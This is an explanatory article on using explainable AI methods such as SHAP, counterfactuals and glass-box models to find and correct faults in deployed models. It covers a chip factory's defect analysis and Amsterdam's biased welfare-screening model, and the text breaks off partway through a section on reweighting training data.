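# Using explainable AI to find and correct faults in deployed models, from management to safety-critical uses

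## How explanations are used to find and correct a model's faults

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing what a machine-learning model's output depends on. Most models now in use learn from past records and combine their inputs through so many internal numbers that nobody can follow the calculation by reading it. An explanation reduces the calculation to something a person can check. It may show that the estimated length of an operation rose mainly because of the patient's age, or that an image classifier reacted to a corner of the picture. Someone who knows the subject may then notice that the model depends on something it should not. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in organisations that use explanations, the users are mostly engineers and scientists looking for such faults.

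### Errors, biases and limitations

A deployed model is one that people already use for real work, and it can have three kinds of fault. An error is a wrong output in one case, such as when a mail program puts a message from the bank in the spam folder. A bias is a consistent skew across many outputs, often to the disadvantage of one group. English does not mark whether a doctor is a man or a woman and Spanish usually must, so a translation program that always chooses the masculine has a bias. A limitation is a condition under which the model stops working well, as when a voice assistant that works in a quiet kitchen fails next to a running tap. The categories overlap, since a bias produces errors and a limitation may affect one group more than others. Researchers tend to call all of these faults bugs.

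Average accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, can hide any of these. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to tell healthy tissue from tissue with breast-cancer metastases. They used slides from two hospitals whose images differ in tint, chosen so that the tint matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. The classifier scored 99.0% on 200 validation images with the same skew. On 6,800 new images, with both hospitals equally common in both diagnoses, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. The validation set held only two images of each rare combination, so a classifier that got only those four images wrong would still have scored 98%.

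The classifier had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In the same study's example of hidden bias, a hair-colour classifier trained on very few images of blond men classified 86.9% of test images correctly overall, but 40.6% in the worst of four groups by sex and hair colour.

Simple data errors can also go unnoticed. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used four years of hospital records to simulate live use of a model that predicts how long operations take. Two-thirds of the way through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, and the swap was not apparent in the model's overall error.

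### From explanation to retest

Finding and fixing such faults is a repeated process. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies of language software and finds that they share three steps, which are to show people explanations, collect their feedback and update the model. Developers must then take a fourth step and test the updated system on data they did not use to make the change.

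In 2016, for example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran an experiment with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Some punctuation marks appeared more often in one group only because of how its contributors wrote. Crowd workers looked at importance scores for each word in ten posts and picked out the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training texts, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process twice more. According to the survey, the classifier did better on new text after every round.

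Computers can produce explanations faster than people can read them, so somebody has to choose which cases to look at. Idahl and colleagues showed why this choice matters by removing every negative review that contained the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A model trained on the rest learned to associate the word with praise, and its accuracy on test reviews containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, no better than chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so someone who opened 20 explanations at random would have had at least an even chance of missing the fault.

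One remedy is to look only at wrong predictions, which helps if the validation data include cases where the fault causes errors. Another is Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups thousands of explanations by similarity so that a person can inspect a few from each cluster. However, Delzer and Bender could not get usable clusters from it for the hair-colour images or for the tissue images described above.

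The person who judges the explanations needs to know the subject more than the software. For a model that classifies medical records, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest doctors, because developers seldom know enough medicine. But studies in the survey found that people comment on the few inputs that surprise them most and ignore the rest, and that lay people are poor at judging how much to correct a weight. In one experiment, people who saw all of a model's internals became less able to spot its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in.

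What the judge finds can lead to a decision correction, a model correction or a process correction.

A decision correction changes one output and leaves the model unchanged. A hospital scheduler who sees that an estimate was based on the wrong room number can type in a better figure, but the model may well make the same mistake again. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 case in which a model for knee X-rays first predicted clinical signs of osteoarthritis and then computed its answer from them, so an expert could correct a predicted sign and let the model recompute the answer.

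Correcting a model means changing its data, weights or activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers), which affects all future predictions. The most direct way is to edit the weights. In a 2020 study in the survey, a user's feedback raised a word's weight by 20% for the class it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other. This worked, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that nobody knows why 20% should be the right amount. Another way is to fix wrong labels or delete misleading words in the training data, then retrain the model.

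The third way is to change the training. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for text classifiers. Its example is a hate-speech model that reacts to the word "muslims" regardless of the rest of the sentence. A user clicks the word to mark it as irrelevant, and the tool retrains the model, penalizing any importance the word still has.

Such penalties can fail to stop a model from relying on the wrong feature. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes a toy task in which images in the target class contain either a green circle or a pink triangle, but in the training data they all also contain a yellow square. The model has two slots for visual patterns. If a user forbids the square in the first slot, the model can learn it again in the second.

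A process correction changes the work or equipment that the model describes. If explanations link a factory's rejected parts to one oven setting, engineers adjust the oven rather than the model. The explanation has to meet a higher standard here than in the other two corrections, because it shows what the model depends on, which may not be what causes the defects.

Retesting matters because a correction that raises accuracy on some data often lowers it on other data. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues trained a hate-speech model on one collection of posts, penalised its use of group names, and tested it on three other collections. They simulated the user's clicks from a list of group names. With one version of the penalty, accuracy rose on two of the collections, from 88.2% to 90.1% and from 67.2% to 67.9%, but fell on the third, from 64.5% to 62.3%. On film reviews from a new source, a similar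 correction raised accuracy from 82.0% to 94.5%.

Delzer and Bender got similar results in 2026 when they compared five correction methods. Those that drew on explanations generally beat those that did not. On the tissue images, the best method raised accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3%, and accuracy on the worst group from 9.2% to 68.7%. But the method that did best across all their datasets failed on a second, less skewed version of the tissue data, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and the worst group's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Part of the trouble was again the validation set, which had two images per rare group and so gave them little basis for choosing between versions of a corrected model. The fresh data in the last step should come from somewhere the shortcut does not hold, such as another hospital, because a test set from the original source will repeat the original skew.

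### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much an input contributed to one prediction. The best-known kind uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For example, a model with two inputs, A and B, might output 10 with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. How much each input adds depends on which one comes first, so the method averages what it adds over both orders.

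| Order | Rise from A | Rise from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The two scores sum to 50, the full rise from 10 to 60. Alone, A adds 20 and B adds 10. The other 20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only "A 30, B 20" cannot tell that this joint effect exists.

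With n inputs, the score for input i is a weighted sum over every set S of the other inputs:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. Three earlier methods had used Shapley values to explain model predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on them and called its version SHAP. It showed that among methods that write a prediction as a base value plus one score per input, only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The base value and scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's score must not fall.

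Twenty inputs already make more than a million sets, so most software estimates the scores from a sample, although Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a fast exact method for models built from decision trees. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap by averaging over values from the data. The usual shortcut in this calculation treats the inputs as independent. When they are not, the scores may reflect combinations that never occur, such as a six-year-old who has smoked for forty years.

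The same arithmetic can divide up a model's error instead of its output, which is useful for monitoring a model after deployment. In the hospital replay, the chart for room 6 jumped as soon as the labels changed. A spike in the chart for general anaesthesia led Lundberg, Erion and colleagues to a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed. They also found that one input, a record of atrial fibrillation (a heart-rhythm disorder), improved the predictions at first but made them worse by the end, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers, found that monitoring is one of the most common subjects in research on explanations in live systems, but that researchers had not done enough to check whether the explanations themselves were reliable.

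For images, software usually displays the attribution as a heatmap over the picture. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the network from the output. At each layer, it divides the output among the neurons in proportion to what each passed forward, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the output. Delzer and Bender trained a smile detector on photographs in which smiling faces mostly carried a bolder watermark, and the heatmaps highlighted the watermark. A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered but not which property of that part, so it works much less well for something like tint, which covers the whole image.

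SHAP scores and heatmaps of this kind are post hoc explanations: software computes them for a trained model that people cannot read directly. A glass-box model needs no such step, because people can read its full calculation. A common form is a sum with one curve per input:

g(y) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

In this formula, y is the prediction and b is a starting value. Each f is a curve that turns one input, such as age, into an amount to add or subtract. The function g puts the prediction on a scale where adding makes sense, which for a yes-or-no outcome is usually the logarithm of the odds. A doctor can read the age curve to see what the model does with a patient of 80, and can redraw a curve that makes no medical sense. However, a plain sum cannot represent joint effects. If g leaves y unchanged, no such sum can reproduce the example above, since 10 plus A's 20 plus B's 10 makes 40 and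 the model's output was 60. Designers can add terms for pairs of inputs, though this makes the model somewhat harder to read.

A readable model can also mislead. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the true relationship more curved, a linear model began to put weight on inputs that had nothing to do with the outcome.

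A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's output. If a slight shift in tint changes the output from "healthy" to "cancer", a pathologist can see that the tissue is the same and the model is wrong. The altered image can then be added to the training data with its original label. The best method overall in Delzer and Bender's comparison works this way, although their tests used a second model in place of the human expert.

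To find a concept direction, a researcher collects images with and without a property, such as a tint, records the network's activations for both sets, and computes the direction that separates them. How strongly the model's output changes along that direction measures how much the model depends on the property. To correct the model, the researcher can replace the component of each image's activations along that direction with the average for images without the property. This changes the activations for every image, so if the network represents tint and tumour along similar directions, it also removes some of the information about the tumour.

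### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. The most useful explanations for debugging are often faithful but implausible, such as a heatmap that highlights a watermark. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful do the most harm, because they lead reviewers to approve faulty models.

A chart of input scores may give no sign that the scores misrepresent the model. Before exact SHAP scores, an older method for decision trees credited each input for the steps it accounted for on the way to a prediction. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tested it on trees whose output required several inputs to be present together, so that all of them mattered equally. The method gave much less credit to inputs near the top of the tree. An input's score could even fall when the model was changed to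 depend on it more.

Checking an explanation's faithfulness means changing what it singles out and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Lee, Liu and colleagues give an example in which one neuron makes the translation program choose the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "man", which would be ordinary grammar. Both interpretations fit every training sentence, so only sentences about doctors who aren't men, or men who aren't doctors, can show which is right. A correction based on the wrong interpretation would damage a part of the model that worked.

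They argue that an explanation is fit for evaluating a model only if it can be proved wrong, holds up on new data, and predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. One of the four is the sparse autoencoder, which searches a language model's activations for concept directions without labelled examples. In one 2024 test, a direction for refusing requests that researchers had found with chat text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

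Building the explanation into the model solves part of the problem. Bontempelli and colleagues study models that first detect a set of concepts and then add them up with visible weights, so the concepts and weights fully determine the answer, but how the model detects each concept is still opaque. A concept that responds to yellow squares may be responding to the colour, the shape or both, and the user cannot tell which without a further post hoc explanation.

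### Where the approach came from

The first programs to support this kind of debugging were the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned with rules that people had written. They did not have the faithfulness problem because they could explain a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter on a system called TEIRESIAS, describes an expert who notices a wrong conclusion, traces it through the system's explanations and adds a rule that corrects it.

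Models that learn from data have no written rules to look up. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues asked how ordinary users could correct programs that had learned from them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises their approach as an exchange in which the program explains how it reached a wrong result and the user explains back where it went wrong. They tried it with nine students and then with 74 local people, almost none of whom could program. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues reported that a system of this kind increased people's understanding of the model by 52%, and that they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a conventional system.

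Those early studies used simple word-counting models whose weights a person could read off a bar chart. Post hoc methods such as SHAP later made it possible to get explanations for models that nobody could read directly, but studies of people repairing such models were slow to follow. Only two of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey used pre-trained language models, the type behind today's chatbots.

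By 2026, language models had begun to do some of the work of interpreting explanations. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the stretches of sound that had driven a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models described these stretches, and another language model identified what the descriptions had in common. They tested the method on sound clips chosen so that they knew which misleading correlations were present. One shortcut the method uncovered was a classifier's use of laughter to predict applause.

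## A chip factory that used explanations to find the causes of defects

A plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, makes transistor chips for uses such as power transmission and electric drives. When it belonged to Hitachi ABB Power Grids, three researchers from the university ETH Zurich helped it look for the causes of its defects. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022), which first appeared online in December 2021, describes the work. The researchers trained a model to predict how many chips would pass the final test, then used explanations of the model to find out what was wrong with the factory. The plant corrected its process by changing which machines it used, and nobody set out to repair the model.

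The chips start as wafers, which are thin slices of silicon. Wafers travel in batches of 25 through 200 processes that add impurities, grow insulating layers, print patterns with ultraviolet light, etch material away and deposit metal. The plant then cuts each wafer into 62 chips and tests every one. The share that passes is called the yield. Because the test comes at the end, it is hard to tell from a failed chip which process spoiled it.

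### From predictions to a ranking of processes

The company supplied records of 1,197 batches, covering about 1.8 million chips. Each batch had 3,614 production parameters, such as the average gas pressure in a machine or the number of scratches on the wafers. The company rescaled the yields to keep the real figures secret, giving the worst batch a score of 0 and the best 100. The average was 82.1 and about half the batches scored above 85.5, but roughly one in ten fell below 65. The researchers wanted to know what had gone wrong in the low-scoring batches.

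Only one parameter, from process 25, had a correlation with yield above 0.25. But correlation can miss a machine that causes trouble only for wafers that also went through a particular machine in another process. The researchers therefore used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can represent such combinations. On 240 batches kept out of training, its predictions were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the best linear model and 9.1 for always guessing the average yield.

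They then computed a SHAP value for every parameter in every training batch. A value of −5 means that the parameter lowered that batch's predicted yield by five points. Engineers repair processes rather than parameters, so the researchers combined the values into one importance score per process:

Φ(j) = (1/M) Σ |φ(i, j)|, summed over all M batches

Θ(k) = Σ Φ(j), summed over the parameters j that belong to process k

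Here φ(i, j) is the SHAP value of parameter j in batch i, Φ(j) is the parameter's average effect regardless of sign, and Θ(k) is the importance of process k. Ignoring the signs keeps a parameter's effects from canceling out when it raises yield in some batches and lowers it in others. A process with a high Θ(k) accounts for much of the variation in predicted yield. The researchers looked for variation because when a process sometimes goes well and sometimes badly, the factory can learn to repeat the good results.

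Process 25, which implants impurities in the silicon, came first with a score of 4.18. Process 166, an etching step, came second with 2.30. Of the 200 processes, 159 scored below 0.1. The plant was busy and test wafers are expensive, so the company agreed to try only two changes, one for each of the top two processes.

The parameters in these two processes were all measurements, so the engineers could not adjust them directly. The engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine had handled the batch. The researchers therefore added up the SHAP values for each process in each batch and averaged the totals by machine.

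| Process | Machine | Average contribution to predicted yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 (implantation) | QI613 | −13.40 |
| 25 (implantation) | QI614 | −11.42 |
| 25 (implantation) | QI615 | +2.40 |
| 166 (etching) | QP211 | −0.86 |
| 166 (etching) | QP212 | +1.57 |
| 166 (etching) | QP232 | −12.54 |
| 166 (etching) | QP233 | −13.48 |

The proposed changes were to send wafers through QI615 for implantation and QP212 for etching. The other machines could do work elsewhere in the plant that had no estimated influence on yield.

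### Why the ranking could not prove a cause

Among the 240 held-out batches, those that had gone through both recommended machines had a yield 22.7 points higher than the rest. This does not show that rerouting wafers would raise the yield, because the batches may have differed in other ways. For instance, one machine may have been busiest in a month when the silicon was poor.

SHAP values cannot show what causes a defect, because they describe the model rather than the manufacturing process. Suppose a worn pump lowers the pressure in a machine and also sheds dirt onto the wafers. The model may rely heavily on the pressure reading, but an engineer who restores the pressure without replacing the pump will still get dirty wafers.

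The way an explanation method handles missing inputs makes this harder. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version measures how the prediction changes when someone forces an input to a different value. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the input's value, which also gives information about related inputs. The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, so they give different results in a chip factory, where the inputs are related.

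Senoner and colleagues' formula is the conditional version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that this version can give credit to an input even if changing it would never change the model's output. The interventional version avoids that problem but introduces the impossible input combinations mentioned earlier. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds that the interventional version misses indirect effects. If a furnace early in the line makes a layer too thick, and the layer's thickness is also an input to the model, the thickness may get all the credit and the furnace none. The paper proposes building what people already know about which inputs cause which into the calculation.

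Another option is to estimate the effect of an action from the start. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024) does this for sending production lots back for rework at an LED factory. These estimates still depend on records of whatever influenced the earlier decisions.

Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their method works from correlations and cannot guarantee that the factors it identifies cause the defects. They treat its output as a suggestion for engineers to examine and then test.

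### The experiment and the rollout

For the test, the company made a new batch of 24 wafers and divided it into four groups of six, or 372 chips per group. All the wafers went through the same machines except in processes 25 and 166. The control group used the lowest-scoring machine for both processes, two groups each used one recommended machine, and the last group used both recommended machines. The table shows each group's yield on the rescaled measure.

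| | Etching on QP233 | Etching on QP212 (recommended) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implantation on QI613 | 38.2 (control) | 85.7 |
| Implantation on QI615 (recommended) | 50.6 | 86.0 |

A bad month or poor silicon would have affected all four groups, so neither can explain the 47.8-point gap between the control group and the group with both changes. The gap is larger than the 22.7 points in the historical records because the control wafers went through the worst machine at both steps.

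The study's best-known result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, compares the group that had both changes with the average of the historical batches, not with the control group. On the rescaled measure, the group's yield was 86.0 and the historical average was 82.1. That difference is less than four points, while the standard deviation between past batches was 12.3. Six wafers from one batch are too few to measure such a small difference reliably. A yield of 86.0 is also close to that of the median historical batch, so most of the benefit would come from having fewer bad batches.

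The evidence is much stronger for the etching change than for the implantation change. The better etching machine alone raised the yield by 47.5 points. The better implantation machine raised it by 12.4 points with the worse etching machine, but by only 0.3 points with the better one. Implantation still had the higher importance score. Senoner and colleagues explain that the score reflects how often a problem occurred as well as how bad it was, and the worst implantation machines had handled more of the past batches.

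They also say that the two gains can't be added because nobody can restore a damaged chip. This explanation doesn't quite fit the numbers. If each bad machine simply ruined some chips, replacing the implantation machine should have saved at least as many chips with the good etching machine as with the bad one, but it saved far fewer. Chance could explain this in such small groups, but the experiment leaves it uncertain how much replacing the implantation machine helps.

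When the researchers presented the results, the plant's experts suggested physical causes for both problems. The two low-scoring implantation machines were prone to particles that made chips fail. One type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers and damaged the chips at four positions.

The company then adopted the method and applied it to a different transistor chip, whose low yield nobody could explain. The scores pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers made one change to address each. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than it had been from February to June. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence* attributes a reduction of over 50% to an experiment, but it came from this rollout. The figure has the advantage of covering normal production rather than 24 wafers, but it is a before-and-after comparison with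 no control group, so it would include the effect of anything else that improved at the plant that summer.

### What traditional methods missed

For the first chip, the researchers tried the lasso, a linear method that gives zero weight to inputs that don't help its predictions. It kept only the one parameter in process 25 that already had a clear correlation with yield, and found nothing in process 166, where the machines were scratching wafers. Adding squared terms and combinations of parameters did not help. A single decision tree did no better on process 166. It indicated that QP233 had no bad effect, but in the experiment, wafers etched on that machine yielded 35 to 48 points less than comparable wafers etched on QP212.

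For the second chip, the company had missed both etching processes using its usual tools, correlation analysis and its experts' knowledge. The lasso gave every parameter a weight of zero, even with the extra terms.

The study did not compare its scores with the simpler method of listing the average yield for each machine in each of the 200 processes. Because the faults were in particular machines, such a list might have revealed some of them.

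The method also misses some causes of defects. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, it spoils every batch equally, and the records contain no batches made at the right temperature for comparison. Engineers would have to vary the temperature on purpose to find the fault. The model cannot identify unrecorded causes either, such as poor material from a supplier or mistakes in manual work.

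### Objections from chip makers

In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues at IBM (2025) criticise this use of Shapley values because it ignores the order of the processes. They note that the Shapley average includes physically impossible routes, such as forming a pattern without etching. They also object that the scores depend on an arbitrary baseline, usually the average wafer, which ignores the similarity between wafers from the same production lot.

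The order can change which process appears most responsible for a defect. In the earlier example with two inputs, averaging over both orders gave A a score of 30 and B a score of 20. If A always comes before B on the production line, only one order is possible. A then scores 20 and B scores 30, so an engineer would start with B instead of A.

Miyaguchi and colleagues score each measurement by how much the predicted risk of a defect changes when that measurement is added to the earlier ones. They fill in the later measurements from wafers in the same lot. The method removes the impossible routes, but when two processes have a joint effect, it assigns all of that effect to the later one, which may not be the one that needs fixing. When they applied it to 572 wafers from a plant in Albany, New York, the running total of the scores jumped at particular points for some wafers. They suggest that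 the plant could have stopped processing one defective wafer months before its inspection.

Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, cite the Hitachi ABB study among the work they criticise. After each step, their method estimates the lowest defect density that a wafer could still reach if every later step went as well as possible. It attributes any rise in this estimate to the step just completed. In records of 787 wafers from the same plant, the largest rises matched unusually long waits at certain tools, which were the suspected main cause of the defect.

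Neither IBM paper reports a change to the production line, so nobody has shown that these methods lead to better repairs. The Hitachi ABB experiment gives direct evidence about two machine changes, even if the scores that led to them are questionable. Objections to the scores matter more for the rest of the ranking, which the company did not test, and for any factory that acts on the scores without an experiment.

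### When equally accurate models disagree

Senoner and colleagues checked whether their choice of model affected the ranking of the processes by repeating it with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and was about as accurate as their original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, and both led to the same two machines.

Later work suggests that this was a fairly easy test. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets in cases where they made the same prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Pairs of tree-based models averaged 0.68, but a tree-based model and a linear one averaged only 0.42. In a separate comparison, tree-based models and neural networks averaged 0.51. The Hitachi ABB check compared two tree-based models. The researchers had also trained a neural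 network with nearly as low an average error (6.7 points), and including it would have made the test harder. However, Thackshanaramana compared explanations of individual predictions, while the factory's scores average over hundreds of batches, which probably evens out some of the disagreement.

Models can rank the less important inputs differently and still agree on the most important ones. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated credit scores from a known formula with four inputs and trained five kinds of model on them. All five agreed on the top two inputs, but two models reversed the order of the bottom two, whose true importance was almost equal.

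The disagreement was more practical in a study of a factory that moulds plastic trim for car windshields, because an engineer would have adjusted different controls depending on the model. In *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained two tree-based models that made the same number of each kind of error on the test data, then used SHAP to list the settings that mattered most to each model. Both lists began with injection pressure and shared three other settings. One list also had two screw speeds and a barrel temperature, while the other had a different barrel temperature and a mould temperature.

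The models were weak. They were right about 99.02% of the test products, but calling every product good would have scored 99.00%, and they caught only 15 of the 40 defective ones. Hong and colleagues nevertheless report that their recommended settings cut the defect rate from 1.00% to 0.21% with one model and 0.13% with the other. They calculated these rates from past products that happened to fall within the recommended ranges, with 2 defects among 971 products for the first model and 3 among 2,317 for the second. Like the 22.7-point difference at Hitachi ABB, this evidence comes from old records, and they did not go on to run the machines at those settings.

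## Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias from an explainable welfare-screening model

The city of Amsterdam found a bias in a model for screening welfare applications and corrected it. Unlike the windshield-trim researchers, it then tested the corrected model in a live trial on new applications. The model was now biased against the opposite groups, and the city abandoned the project.

The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. Until then, caseworkers had read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more errors, and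 expected it to save €2.4 million a year. Employees still decided whether to reject a flagged application. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the case deserved an investigation, another carried it out, and a third, from a different department, made the decision.

Independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are fairly rare, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) points out. This one was possible because the city gave its model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and ran the journalists' tests on records that privacy law did not allow it to share. The city returned only totals for each group, and its rerun did not exactly match its own earlier results, although the overall pattern was the same. Most of the figures below come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build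 an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### What people could read in the model

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a glass-box model that builds its curve for each input from many small decision trees. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It scored each application and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

Staff could therefore see which facts had raised a particular score, and journalists could change an invented applicant's details and see how the score changed. Before any test, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and the city removed age and some other variables. A list of the model's inputs would have been enough to prompt this correction. In *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*,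 a researcher at the Dutch statistics office, CBS, had already concluded that explainability usually means that scientists can explain an algorithm to each other, not to ordinary citizens.

The curves could not show whether the model treated migrants fairly. Nationality was not an input, so it had no curve, but other inputs can correlate with it. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives the example of a school that stops using nationality to select pupils but still admits hardly any foreigners, because it uses postcode, which correlates with nationality. Smart Check left out postcodes too, but if people with several past addresses get higher scores, the curve looks the same whether those people are mostly migrants or mostly students.

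With nationality recorded separately, an analyst could average each input's contribution for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, much as the chip researchers averaged contributions by machine. The averages would show which inputs raise one group's scores, but not whether the higher scores were deserved. Someone would have to investigate the applications and count the mistakes in each group to determine that.

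### The first test

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The results arrived in May 2022. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

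The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Four measures and two answers

All these comparisons use the city's chosen measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures of the same model give different results. The table shows the figures Lighthouse Reports published for the original model, plus a last row derived from them.

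| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, of the blameless | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Missed, of those worth investigating | 55.6% | 40.8% |

By the city's measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong also had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants.

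The two results are compatible because the groups had different base rates, or shares of people whose applications were worth investigating. The table gives the figures needed to calculate them. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of blameless Dutch applicants, so 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, of the group were blameless and the base rate was 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 ÷ 43.88 gives 40% blameless and a base rate of 60%.

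In a study of scores that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the base rate ties the errors together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of blameless people whom the model flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people worth investigating whom the model misses. The formula holds for any classifier and any group in which it flags at least one person correctly. For Dutch applicants it gives 0.887 × 0.656 × 0.444, the 26% in the table.

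Suppose Smart Check's flags were equally reliable for both groups, and it missed the same share of the applicants it should have flagged in each. Only the first factor would then differ, at 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch ones. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would be 1.67 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch one. So when base rates differ, FPR, FNR and PPV cannot all be equal across the groups, unless the model never flags a blameless person or never flags anyone who isn't blameless. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also requires that unflagged people be equally likely to be blameless in both groups, so the only exceptions it allows are equal base rates and perfect separation of the two outcomes.

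Any two of the three can still be equal across groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows, for instance, that a model can miss the same share of each group and flag each group equally reliably if its false positive rates are allowed to differ.

Reducing bias by one measure does not have to increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports writes that it always does. If Smart Check had flagged 400 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, 150 of them wrongly, the first three rows of the table would be equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, despite the different base rates. Such a result is arithmetically possible, though it might be hard to get from real scores.

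The same example shows a weakness in the city's measure. The 150 people wrongly flagged in each group would come from 530 blameless Dutch applicants but only 403 blameless non-Dutch ones, so a blameless applicant's chance of being flagged would be 28% if Dutch and 37% if not. With these base rates, a model that fully satisfied the city's measure would still be about 30% more likely to flag a blameless non-Dutch applicant for investigation. Whether that is unfair is disputed, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. The city rejected a different measure, the share of flags that are wrong, because it considered this a measure of efficiency that ignored the effect on vulnerable groups.

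### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. This method, called reweighting, doesn't change the records or their labels. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a common version works.

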